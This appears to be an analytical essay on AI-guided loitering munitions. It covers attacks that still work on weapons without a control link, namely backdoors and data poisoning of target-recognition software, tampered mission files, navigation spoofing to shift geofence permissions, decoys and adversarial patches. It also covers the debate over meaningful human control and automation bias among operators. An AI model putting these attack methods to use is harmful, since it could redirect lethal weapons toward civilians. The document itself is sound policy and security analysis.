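National Security Journal reports weak guidance algorithms and inconsistent results from Russia's Lancet-3 loitering munition, and quotes one sceptic who would rather have three standard drones than one with onboard AI. That preference is reasonable in some conditions. If each standard drone has a 43% chance of hitting, as in Jajcay's count, three of them have about an 81% chance of at least one hit. At 15% each, the chance is only 39%. Both results assume that the drones succeed or fail independently, which is not the case when a jammer beside the target can bring down all three. The price of onboard AI also varies widely. The Fourth Law puts its module at $50 to $100, which would add at most a fifth to the cost of a $500 sortie, but a drone that searches for targets needs better cameras and more computing power.

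Target recognition is hardest in cases where mistakes endanger civilians. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* considers it feasible for the V2U to identify armoured vehicles but very difficult for it to identify civilian vehicles that soldiers are using. Many soldiers near the front travel in such cars and vans. Software can learn to recognise a van, but soldiers and farmers may drive the same model. Bondar writes that Russia has kept using and refining the V2U despite civilian casualties, though casualties alone cannot show whether the software misidentified its targets or its users cared little about what it hit.

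## Attacks that still work on a weapon without a link

Removing the control link stops only the attacks that go through it. The remaining attacks go through the software and data loaded before launch, or through the sensors the weapon uses to navigate and find its target. Those sensors register whatever an enemy puts in front of them. Most of these attacks also work on remotely controlled weapons.

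### Parts, software and data loaded before launch

An attacker can plant a fault in the hardware at the factory, or later through a distributor or repair workshop. The supply chains are long and often cross borders, as the V2U's do. No army can inspect every chip, so buyers rely on trusted suppliers and on testing samples. The fault also needs a trigger, which could be a radio message if the weapon has a link. Without a link, the trigger has to be a date, a place or something the sensors detect, so removing the link does make this attack harder.

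More people handle the software, and much of it is shared. ArduPilot, the free autopilot in the Spiderweb drones, takes contributions from volunteers, so many people can check the code, but a saboteur can also submit a change to it. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered a new version of the Pentagon's directive also mentions adapting commercial and open-source AI. A week later, Senator Gallego wrote to the US defence secretary to ask how he would stop adversaries from manipulating hastily fielded weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He argued that an enemy might want to cause an incident on an ally's territory because the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there, but he cited no case of anyone doing so.

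Recognition software learns from a very large number of labelled pictures which colours, textures and patterns go with each label, as Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Anyone who can add pictures or change labels can therefore teach it a false association, for example that a truck with a certain mark on its roof is civilian. This attack, called data poisoning, requires access to the picture collection, the contractor who labels it, or a ready-made model that the developers start from.

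Ordinary testing is a poor defence against poisoning because poisoned software behaves normally on every picture without the mark, so it could pass a test on 10,000 unmarked pictures and still fail on the first marked truck. Developers can do better by recording where each picture came from and comparing the model's results with those of a second model trained on separate data. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, notes that the Pentagon already tells testers, in a manual, to try adversarial inputs and examine how attackers could exploit data, models and sensors. There seems to be no public case of anyone poisoning the software of a fielded weapon, though a successful attack might look like an ordinary malfunction.

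Updates and mission files go onto the weapon last. The mission files hold the target's coordinates, the area in which the weapon may attack, the places it must avoid and perhaps stored images of the ground. Changing the target's latitude by a thousandth of a degree moves the aim point about 111 metres, enough to shift it from a depot to the houses across the road. To make such a change, an attacker has to reach the planning computer or the drive that carries the files, and the malware at Creech Air Force Base spread on portable drives.

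The standard defence is a digital signature, which lets the weapon reject any file that someone has altered after an authorised person signed it. A signature cannot show that the coordinates were right when the file was signed, or that the signer's computer had not been compromised. A pilot watching video might notice that the drone is heading for the wrong building, but nobody can correct the files on a weapon without a link after it has been launched.

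### Navigation without satellites

Many weapons without a control link use satellite navigation, so jamming and spoofing its signals still works against them. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) cites this vulnerability as a reason for drones to work out their position from their own sensors and a stored map.

The oldest method that needs no outside signal is inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure rotation. From a known starting point, a computer adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speed to get position. An enemy has nothing to jam or spoof, but the computer also adds up every small error in the instruments. For flights of a few minutes, the position errors are roughly

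from a constant accelerometer error: ½ × error × time²

from a constant gyroscope drift: ⅙ × gravity × drift rate × time³

Suppose an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, about a thousandth of gravity. The position is then wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. A gyroscope error does more damage over time because the computer loses track of which way is down and starts counting part of gravity as forward acceleration. With a drift of 10 degrees an hour, the gyroscope adds about 17 metres of error in the first minute and about 17 km within ten. (The figures are illustrative. Better instruments drift far less and cost far more.)

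A camera slows this growth. Software can track how the ground moves through the picture and combine that with the inertial measurements. *NGPS* (2026) describes this technique, visual-inertial odometry, as the primary solution for navigating without GPS. The error then depends mainly on the distance flown. A drone that misjudges distance by 1% is 10 metres out after 1 km and 1 km out after 100 km. *SASGeo* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) explains that such a drone needs an occasional fix on its true position to limit the drift. With a good fix every 5 km, the same drone would never be much more than 50 metres out.

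Map matching estimates the drone's position by comparing the view below with stored images or maps. Snow, low sun, a different viewing angle or an out-of-date map can spoil the comparison, so some developers match the layout of roads, rivers and buildings instead of their appearance. Trukhina and Vashkelis tried this in 220 simulated trials. Methods that compared the layout ranked the right place first in about 95% of trials, compared with 58.6% for a simple summary of the scene. One wrong match in twenty is still a serious problem if the drone accepts it, because the error can move its estimated position to another village with a similar crossroads. The software also has to recognise when nothing on the map matches, which Trukhina and Vashkelis leave for later work to test.

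*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) reports real flights. In one, the team deliberately gave the software a wrong starting position, and the error fell to about 4 metres once the drone had detected some trees. In another, the software started 32 metres off and recovered by the end of the flight. The software did better in built-up areas, which have more distinctive objects. Flights longer than 1 km ended because the battery ran low. No enemy was interfering, and a few kilometres is a short trip for a strike drone, but Ukraine's long-range drones already rely on similar map matching in combat. To deceive a drone that navigates this way, an enemy would have to change the stored map or hide a lot of the landscape, which is much harder than transmitting a false signal.

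Position errors matter most when the weapon's permission to attack depends on where it is. Oktenli calls the set of actions that the software may take without fresh human input the "permission state", which can depend on reliable navigation and a geofence, a boundary stored in the software. Suppose a weapon may attack armoured vehicles anywhere in a square 2 km on a side, and a village lies 300 metres beyond the edge. A 400-metre position error in the wrong direction would make the software place the near end of the village inside the square.

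A cautious designer can keep the weapon inside the boundary by a margin equal to its largest possible position error. With a possible error of 300 metres, the usable square shrinks to 1.4 km on a side, about half the original area. With a possible error of 1 km, no usable area remains and the weapon should not attack at all. Drift therefore prevents some missions, but it need not cause unintended deaths if the software does not underestimate it.

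Spoofing is more dangerous than drift because the software treats the false position as accurate and does not widen its margin. An enemy could use it to put a protected place inside the boundary, to make the weapon hold fire by placing its calculated position outside the boundary, or to influence when the weapon regains a permission it had lost. The inertial instruments offer some protection. The software can reject a sudden jump of 500 metres as physically impossible. A slow shift in the false position is harder to tell from the instruments' own error, especially with cheap instruments, whose larger errors can hide a larger shift.

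### Decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns

An enemy can deceive a weapon's camera by changing what appears in front of it, which requires no access to the weapon. Recognition software gives each part of a picture a score for each kind of object, and reports a tank when the score for "tank" passes a threshold. Camouflage lowers the score by hiding the features the software was trained to recognise, while a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, raises it by copying them. An adversarial pattern changes the score with colours and shapes found by a computer search, which need not look like anything to a person. The search works best with a copy of the software under attack.

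In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks with black-and-white stripes painted on their bodywork and tyres. Ukraine was then attacking supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, partly with the American-made Hornet drone. Todd Humphreys, who led the 2012 spoofing test, told RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck look different from the pictures used to train the software, and that it may be more effective than many people realise. He expected any one design to stop working soon, once developers retrained the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* adds that paint may barely show up on thermal cameras, and that the stripes could make the trucks easier for people to spot.

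The case shows what Russian crews feared but little about whether the paint worked, because nobody has published a count of drones that missed striped trucks. The Hornet's operator reportedly still picks the target, which the software may have flagged. An operator who sees a striped truck can still pick it, so the paint would mainly deprive him of the software's help in finding it. A weapon that searched without an operator, however, might fly past the truck.

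Retraining also lets the enemy influence what the software learns, because the enemy decides what its own vehicles look like. If enemy soldiers start driving civilian-looking lorries and developers add pictures of them to the training set, the software may become more likely to attack lorries in general. De Cubber makes the related point that software trained on military buses should not extend that category to school buses.

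### How far laboratory results carry over

Published studies of adversarial patterns often report very high success rates, but the rates drop sharply under more realistic conditions.

In *VFACamou*, for instance, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing in military colours to hide a person from detection software. In simulation, the clothing defeated the detector it was designed against in 93% of cases, and two other detectors in 56% and 40%. Clothing designed against a different detector defeated that detector in 67% of cases, but the hardest of the others in only 14%. An enemy who doesn't know which software a weapon runs should expect results closer to the lower figures. The simulated cameras looked down at angles of 2 to 18 degrees, much shallower than the view from a drone overhead.

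Yan and colleagues also printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed one wearer from a drone. They counted a frame as a success whenever the software missed the wearer, even if it would also have missed him in ordinary clothes. Their physical test therefore does not isolate the pattern's effect.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) inserted patches into overhead images of cars. An optimised patch on the roof cut the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 56% to 6%, while a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to their optimised designs, and their measure of the detector's confidence supports this, but the random pattern alone produced a drop of 36 points in average precision, against 50 for the optimised roof patch.

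The best place for a patch also differed between digital and physical tests. Strips around the car reduced the detector's confidence most in the digital tests, but roof patches generally did better in the physical ones, whose results the paper's table credits to earlier work. The roof patches lowered average confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the site, though a detector may still find the car when its confidence has fallen.

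*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports the most careful of the recent tests, and the least encouraging for attackers. The researchers designed roof decals using only colours that a particular printer could reproduce, and compared each with an ordinary decal of the same size. On four object detectors, the optimised decal's success rate was never more than 2.6 percentage points above the ordinary decal's. Software that labels every pixel was more vulnerable, but the effect depended heavily on height. In simulation, with the camera pointing almost straight down, the decal succeeded against one such model in 69% of cases from 19–30 metres and in under 4% from 50–63 metres, because the camera blurs fine detail from further away.

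The same study helps explain why pictures of these attacks look so dramatic. A pattern designed for a single image erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, while a pattern that had to work on every vehicle, from every height and angle, erased 6.5%. A crew painting a real truck needs the second kind, since it cannot know what picture the drone will take.

For a physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of pictures taken at those distances. A sample that small can rule out only success rates above 13.3% (at 95% confidence), so the decals could still work as often as they did in simulation, where the rate was 12.1%. The researchers warn against applying the 13.3% limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

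Small physical tests are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars in its real-world trials, and *ColorFD* (2026) says that researchers test physical attacks on overhead detectors mostly on computers and too little outdoors.

Success in single frames is also a poor guide to success over a whole flight. If each frame were independent, the 56% success rate in the clothing study would mean that the pattern hid its wearer through ten frames in a row only 0.3% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure is between 0.3% and 56%, but a circling drone gets many different views. Repeated views help an enemy who wants to cause a false detection if the weapon attacks after a detection in just one frame. Designers can reduce that risk by requiring the detection to persist. They can also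 add a thermal camera, or software that finds and removes suspicious patches. Shrestha and colleagues list several such software defences but did not test any.

These studies measure how well an enemy can hide its vehicles and soldiers. Success at hiding is poor evidence that the same methods could make a weapon attack the wrong thing. Decoys already cause such attacks without any knowledge of the weapon's software, and on present evidence they deserve more concern than printed patterns. A decoy near a village could also draw an attack there, with nobody watching to stop it.

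### What the sender loses with the downlink

When a piloted drone dives on an inflatable tank, the video may show the pilot the mistake in time to turn away, and if it doesn't, analysts can review the recording later. A weapon without a downlink sends back no video, and any recording on board is usually destroyed when the warhead explodes. The side that launched it may count a destroyed tank and send fewer weapons to that sector, while the enemy knows which decoy worked.

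This also slows the response to new tricks. Humphreys' remedy for striped trucks requires thousands of pictures of them, and drone video is one of the main sources. An army that sent out only one-way weapons that transmit nothing would need separate reconnaissance aircraft to collect the pictures. Other aircraft could also check the results of strikes, but all these aircraft would need links of their own or have to come home.

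Defenders of independent weapons can rightly reply that a link offers little protection against a good decoy or a smoke screen, because a remote operator looks through the same camera. People shoot at decoys too, and an operator with a poor connection may see a worse picture than the software does. But an operator can still catch some of the software's mistakes, because different things often fool people and software, as the striped trucks suggest. If a deception fools the software half the time and a watching operator one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, it fools both one time in ten. Much of that benefit disappears if operators simply accept whatever the software highlights.

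A second reply is that an enemy has little time to attack a one-way weapon. It has perhaps fifteen minutes to interfere with a small drone in flight, and cannot keep trying commands and watching the response, as it could if the drone had a link. The short flight helps against attacks that need interaction, but much less against poisoned data or a tampered map, which an attacker may have had months to prepare. The enemy can also study wreckage, as Ukrainian specialists have done with the V2U, and prepare for the next weapon with the same software. Designers can encrypt the stored software or have the weapon erase it, though a dud may fail to erase anything.

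The table compares the three designs, taking the backup to be terminal guidance only.

| Attack | Remotely controlled | Backup-guided | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Usually ends the attack | Fails if the operator has already chosen a target | No effect |
| Intercepting the video | Works if the link lacks encryption | Same, while the link lasts | No effect |
| Taking over the command channel | Possible, but hard if the link has authentication | Same, while the link lasts | No effect |
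| Breaking into the ground station | Attacker can send commands in flight | Same, while the link lasts | Attacker can alter files only before launch |
| Tampering with parts, software or mission files | Operator may notice and intervene, if the controls still work | Operator may notice while the link lasts | Nobody can intervene after launch |
| Poisoning the training data | Little effect if a person identifies targets | May weaken target suggestions or final guidance | Can change what the weapon attacks |
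| Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | Pilot can often steer by video | Pilot can correct errors until the link fails | Weapon depends on inertial instruments and map matching |
| Decoys and camouflage | Can fool the operator | Can fool the operator, or break the software's lock later | Can fool the software, with no second check |
| Adversarial patterns | Little effect on a person | May hide targets from the software, but the operator can still choose them | May hide targets; evidence from the field is thin |

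## What counts as a human decision to use lethal force

A person decides to send an autonomous weapon but can't correct it after its link is lost. Governments, armed forces and campaigners disagree about whether the decision to send it is enough to count as a human decision to use lethal force, and most hold one of two views about what such a decision has to cover.

Under per-attack approval, a person must look at each target, such as a particular truck, and approve the attack on it. Under a bounded launch, a person limits what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and then releases it. That single decision covers every attack within those limits, including attacks on vehicles the person has never seen.

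Neither view requires a link that works until impact. If a person must approve each attack, the link is needed only until they approve the target. No link is needed after launch if the human decision is to launch the weapon within set limits. Losing the link therefore rules out a human decision only if the attack still needs a person's approval.

What a working link adds under both views is the chance to change the decision, and the value of that chance depends on how much can change during the flight. Suppose that civilian vehicles which the software would mistake for targets drive into the weapon's area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one turns up during a flight of *t* hours is

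1 − e^(−t/2)

This chance is about 4% for a five-minute flight and 63% for a two-hour patrol. On roads four times as busy, it is 15% even for the five-minute flight. Somebody decided to launch in every case, but the person who launched the two-hour patrol knew much less about what the weapon would encounter. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the general problem that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Limits on area and duration reduce this uncertainty, but by very different amounts from one launch to the next.

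### Which conditions a lost link removes

In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli (2026) compares four lists of what a person needs to control a weapon. The lists come from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, a Washington think tank), the campaign group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The table sorts their conditions by what happens to each when the weapon has no link to an operator.

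| Condition | Who includes it | Without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the weapon behaves | CNAS, Article 36, ICRC | Unaffected, since it comes from testing and training |
| Knowing the target and its surroundings | All four | True at launch at best, then increasingly out of date |
| Noticing changes since the attack was planned | ICRAC | Lost |
| Time to think about the target | ICRAC | Available only before launch |
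| Limits on targets, area and duration | ICRC | Still apply, if navigation and recognition work |
| Power to stop the attack | ICRAC, Article 36, ICRC | Lost |
| Someone who is accountable | Article 36 | Still possible, since somebody launched the weapon |

A weapon without a link can therefore satisfy the CNAS list, but it fails the other three as written. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks those three are too strict. He argues that requiring a power to intervene narrows the concept unreasonably and conflicts with what states already do, and he cites a finding that at least 30 countries use autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive systems.

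That example supports his argument less than it seems to. Most defensive systems protect a ship or a base, and their operators are close enough to switch them off, so these systems largely meet the condition he wants to drop. Homing missiles that nobody can communicate with after launch support his point much better, as do ordinary artillery shells, which nobody can call back once fired.

DiNapoli proposes a simpler test in which control is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can maintain this ability by designing and testing the weapon, operating it, or supervising it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He gives the example of a father walking with two four-year-olds, his own and a neighbour's. The father has spent years teaching his own child to stop at the road, so he can rely on a spoken instruction,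 but he may have to grab the neighbour's child by the hand.

More testing can replace some of the supervision that a lost link removes, but only for things the testers could foresee. If engineers have tested a drone's software on thousands of scenes, an operator has less need to watch how it handles each one. But no amount of testing shows who is parked beside a depot this afternoon, and without a link the operator cannot see this through the drone.

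Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, point out that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning from experience, because its behaviour changes as it learns. A designer can avoid this particular difficulty by freezing the software before launch.

### Control or judgment

These lists are all attempts to define meaningful human control, the standard that many states and campaigners favour. Article 36 introduced it to the international debate in a briefing paper for a 2014 meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. It argued that under existing law and practice, people are already expected to control when, where and how weapons are used, and what effects they have. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict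 the rest. States have never agreed on a definition of meaningful human control.

The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase the Pentagon introduced in a 2012 directive and kept in the 2023 revision. It requires a person to make an informed decision before force is used, but not to approve each engagement. The standard has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

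American officials have consistently rejected the word "control". They say it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not allow, let alone unguided ones. DiNapoli replies that they have sometimes read it too narrowly, as though it meant only steering by hand. He would like the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control, and believes its practice already amounts to a disjointed version of it.

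The two standards, "control" and "judgment", are closer than they seem in the argument over them. Michael Horowitz, the best-known defender of the American position, co-wrote the CNAS list in 2015 with Paul Scharre. Its criteria are informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. A Pentagon official could accept all of that as "judgment". Most versions of "control" differ from "judgment" mainly in requiring that somebody be able to step in after launch, which is impossible with a weapon that has no link.

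Even the American rules cover what happens after launch. Under the 2012 text that Firlej and Taeihagh analyse, a weapon that cannot complete its engagements within the time its commander intended must end them or request further input from an operator. A weapon without a link cannot request input, so this safeguard depends entirely on its software to detect that time has run out and end the engagements.

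DiNapoli quotes the law professor Charlie Trumbull, who defends vagueness by noting that the law of armed conflict already uses loose phrases such as "all feasible precautions", which states can clarify through practice. That is a fair defence of the word "meaningful", but it is less helpful for deciding when a person must have control, because a commander who reads the standard as a duty before launch will buy different weapons from one who reads it as a duty until impact.

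### The case against talking about loops

Michael Horowitz (2025) makes the most direct argument, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that a human decision to use lethal force does not require a live link to the weapon. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, so he is defending a policy he helped shape.

The American directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human to be "in the loop", although officials and commentators often refer to such a rule. Its drafters deliberately left out the phrase.

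Horowitz then argues that the phrase misdescribes uncontroversial weapons. It suggests that a person watches over each attack as it unfolds, which the crews of many ordinary guided weapons cannot do. The human decisions come earlier, when a commander authorises the use of force and an operator fires. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target in an area without communications. Nobody could overrule it after launch, but a commander would have authorised force and a pilot would have fired, as with today's radar-guided AIM-120. In his view, the new missile would differ only in having a smarter seeker.

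Finally, Horowitz distinguishes approving a mission from approving an individual shot, which people conflate when they talk about a human in the loop. Somebody always approves the mission and sends the forces, even if nobody approves the individual shot, so one official can say that a human is always in the loop while another says that no rule requires one. Horowitz would rather have officials talk about human responsibility for the use of force. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because the United States has explicitly promised since 2022 to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions.

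DiNapoli agrees that the loop is a poor guide and gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the "loop" means driving the car, but on the loop if it means keeping a distance from the car ahead. Military usage is also inconsistent. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop, while Horowitz would call the same person the accountable decision-maker.

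Horowitz is right on the narrow point that a human decision to use lethal force does not require supervision until impact. If it did, firing a homing missile or a mortar would not count as one. Any argument that equates losing the link with losing the human decision therefore fails.

A smarter seeker can still make an important difference to what the pilot decides. When he fires at an aircraft on his radar, he has already chosen the target, and the missile has to find it. When he fires towards an area where enemy aircraft are expected, the missile selects the target. He presses the same button in both cases, and the missile may be identical, but in the second he has approved a description and the missile finds something that fits it. A better seeker encourages this second kind of use because it can search a larger area and sort through more objects. DiNapoli reports a related doubt from the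 ICRC, which is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

Horowitz partly anticipates the reply, since he also thinks the surroundings matter a great deal. He thinks it would be easier to show that an autonomous weapon can accurately attack ships or planes than individual people, and harder still to have one judge whether someone is a combatant. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons become easier to envisage as the battlefield becomes "cleaner". He can imagine an unmanned aircraft with permission to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone, but expects an autonomous tank to need a narrower mission and a lot of human oversight. However, he doesn't specify when a launch decision becomes too loose to count as judgment about what the weapon hits. A commander who authorises attacks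 on "enemy bombers" over the sea and one who authorises attacks on "military vehicles" in a town have both made an informed decision in some sense, and both are accountable, but only the first has much idea of what will happen.

### Harder cases

Guided weapons in service and reported attacks show where the two views agree and where they give different answers.

With the homing missile, they agree as long as the pilot has chosen an aircraft. The flight is also short, since a missile averaging one kilometre per second covers 50 km in under a minute. An airliner can still travel about 12 km in that time, so a missile launched into a busy sky could hit one by mistake, which is unlikely if the missile is launched at a tracked aircraft.

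When a drone loses contact after its pilot has locked onto a truck, the pilot has already approved the attack. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on from 1 km away arrives 36 seconds later. A bystander may walk up in that time, and the pilot can no longer intervene. The lock may also slip to another vehicle nearby, which the pilot did not choose and the approval does not cover. Under per-attack approval, the software should abandon the attack if it can no longer reliably tell that it is following the same object, because looking for a replacement would mean making a new decision rather than carrying out the pilot's.

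The two views differ clearly on the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. According to Horowitz, an operator normally controls it directly. When more threats are incoming than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun picks and engages them by itself. In the last few years, Navy ships in the Red Sea have relied on the Phalanx against missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen.

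The gun does not meet the per-attack approval standard, because nobody approves each engagement in automatic mode. It meets the bounded-launch standard about as well as any weapon could, because it fires only at fast objects close to the ship, and only while the mode is on. The operator is also aboard and can see what else is in the area.

The operator can also switch the gun off. Scharre and Horowitz, whom DiNapoli quotes, observed that people may be too slow to stop such defensive systems from making a wrong engagement but can stop them from continuing. If the gun fires at a new object every ten seconds and the operator needs fifteen seconds to notice an error and react, the gun will engage two objects before the operator stops it. A weapon that has lost its link still has its bounds, but the operator can no longer stop it from repeating an error.

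The Harpy, an Israeli drone in use since the early 1990s, searches for and attacks radars without an approved target or an operator who must confirm the attack. Its crew may not know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one. The Harpy is therefore evidence against the claims that searching for an unknown target is new and that states have always regarded it as unacceptable. It is also a precedent for the launch decisions that Horowitz defends.

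The Harpy is also a narrow precedent because it finds its targets by their radar transmissions. Many air-defence radars have quite distinctive signals, and few civilian objects emit anything similar, whereas a great many look like a military lorry to a camera. The crew must still consider where the radar is, since someone may have put it beside a clinic, and recognising the signal does not help with that. Launching a Harpy within set limits against a known air-defence belt leaves a few important things unknown, but the same limits would leave many more unknown for a drone that attacks vehicles.

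The scattered tank formation in Just Security's example is harder to classify because a decision to attack particular tanks may become a decision to attack whatever the weapon takes for a tank in a much larger area. If the tanks have been moving at 20 km/h since reconnaissance saw them twenty minutes earlier, each could be up to 6.7 km from where it was. The formation might have filled one square kilometre, but the tanks could now be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres, which may also contain other units' tanks, wrecks and farm machinery.

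Per-attack approval has lapsed by then, since the person approved that formation and the drones can no longer tell what belonged to it. If they searched anyway, as Just Security points out, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible for an unlawful attack. A bounded launch could cover the search, but only if somebody had decided on one, for example by ordering the drones to attack any tank inside a certain area for the next half hour. The commander would then have had to consider what else was in the area, and would be using an autonomous weapon under the American definition. A commander who approved only the formation, without considering what else was in the area, cannot reasonably treat the search as part of that approval.

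The Kargu-2 in Libya is the hardest case to judge because the facts are missing. If the UN report is right that the drone attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection, nobody could have intervened during the final part of an attack, but it would still be unclear who chose the targets.

The manufacturer's reply that such strikes are the operator's job is evidence of how the company intended crews to use the drone, but weaker evidence of what a particular crew did in a civil war. To tell whether anyone made a human decision in the per-attack sense, an investigator would need to know when the operator last saw the target. For a bounded launch, the investigator would need to know what limits were set before take-off and what the crew knew about the people inside them. A loose launch decision is poorly suited to retreating fighters because, while a radar site probably won't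 change in half an hour, a man who is running away may have dropped his weapon by the time the drone arrives.

### When an operator approves in seconds

The problems described so far arise when a person decides too early. An operator with a perfect link can also fail by approving whatever the software suggests.

The rival camps agree that pressing a button to approve an attack is not enough by itself. Article 36 argued in 2014 that someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not have meaningful control. An American delegation told the UN expert group, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes would be exercising little if any judgment. The Americans were criticizing the word "control", since such an operator might have full control over the weapon, but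 their criticism applies equally to relying on per-attack approval.

Some existing weapons come close to this. The US Army's C-RAM is a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A person certifies the target, but has very little time to do it. One former operator, whom DiNapoli quotes, said that the person just presses the button authorising the weapon to track and destroy the projectile, and that this begins to reach the limits of human reaction. Such quick approval probably does little harm here, since few harmless objects fly like a mortar shell, but it is hard to call it deliberation. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a Weapon A that nobody can override after the initial order, and a Weapon B whose operator has a veto but so little time to use it that they doubt whether a person controls the weapon. If the operator can never use the veto in time, Weapon B gives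 a person no more control than Weapon A.

Besides lack of time, another cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. Firlej and Taeihagh, drawing on earlier research into how people work with machines, add that people often overestimate or underestimate what a system can do, and that they may lose the skill to do a task themselves once they hand it over. For example, an operator who no longer practises recognising vehicles in drone footage becomes less able to check the software that does this task.

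Law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, then a law student, explain in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* why operators might defer to a system even when they have time to spare. An army buys the system because it processes more information than people do, faster and more accurately. Those same advantages give an operator reason to distrust his own judgment when he disagrees with the system. Jensen and Sharp expect people to become more reluctant to overrule the system as it proves more accurate.

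If the software makes one mistake in every 1,000 suggestions and the operator spends ten seconds on each suggestion, he will go nearly three hours, on average, between mistakes. Every suggestion he sees in that time is correct, so he learns to approve them.

Jensen and Sharp want armies to give commanders a built-in way to step back into the decision and to encourage them to use it. They also want to penalise people whose interventions turn out to be wrong and were not justified by the circumstances. These aims conflict because an operator who wrongly overrules the machine would have to explain himself alone, while one who wrongly agrees with it can blame the machine. Unless armies punish careless approvals at least as readily as unjustified interventions, the safe choice for an operator's career will be to approve.

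Their main example is a Soviet officer in the Cold War who declined to report an incoming missile attack, although his computer showed the missiles and rated the data as highly reliable. He had considered information that the computer did not have, and there were in fact no missiles. His decision may have prevented a nuclear war. The case shows that people can reject a computer's high-confidence warning when the stakes are high, but not how often they do, and it is famous because he was right.

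None of this evidence measures how often weapon operators approve bad targets. Firlej and Taeihagh analysed policy documents, and Jensen and Sharp argue about how people are likely to behave. Records of real approvals would not settle the question either, because a careful reviewer and a careless one have similar approval rates when the software is good. Suppose the software suggests 1,000 targets, 10 of them wrong, and neither reviewer rejects a correct target. A reviewer who catches eight of the errors approves 99.2% of suggestions and lets two wrong attacks through, while one who catches a single error approves 99.9% and lets nine through.

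An army could test how readily its operators accept the software's mistakes by planting known errors in its suggestions during training exercises and counting how many the operators catch. To separate automation bias, the tendency to defer to the software, from ordinary error, it would also need a group that judges the same pictures without seeing the suggestions. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of the unaided group mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, and 50% do so when the software has labelled it one. The bias then accounts for the extra 30 percentage points. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know how much the operators contributed to the decisions, even if a human approved every strike.

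Faster targeting makes the problem worse even before a weapon is launched. DiNapoli describes the Gospel, an AI system that Israel has used in Gaza to recommend targets to human analysts. The Israeli military says it aims for a full match between the system's recommendations and the identifications its people make. A full match could mean that analysts check each recommendation independently and find it right, or that they have stopped disagreeing. In earlier conflicts Israel had often run out of good targets, but with AI it could identify new ones faster than it attacked them. If the number of recommendations grows and the number of analysts does not, each recommendation gets less attention. NDTV reports that the American military, in its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, also expects AI to shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it, and accepts that the speed of future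 warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Operators also need to understand what the controls are doing. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The crew were on the bridge with working controls and an intact link to the steering, but steering had shifted from one station to another without their realising it, and for several crucial minutes they did not control the ship. The Navy mainly blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the new touch-screen system had made their errors more likely.

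A link to an operator allows human judgment during an attack but doesn't ensure that anyone exercises it. A planner who studies a radar site for an hour before launching a weapon with set limits may judge the attack more carefully than an operator who has perfect video but only nine seconds for each of a hundred drones. However, only the operator could notice a bus that stops beside the radar after the launch.

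## Ethical arguments for human decisions over killing

Several philosophers think that a careful human decision to launch a weapon is not morally enough if software then picks who dies. Others think that autonomous weapons could make war less cruel because they lack human emotions.

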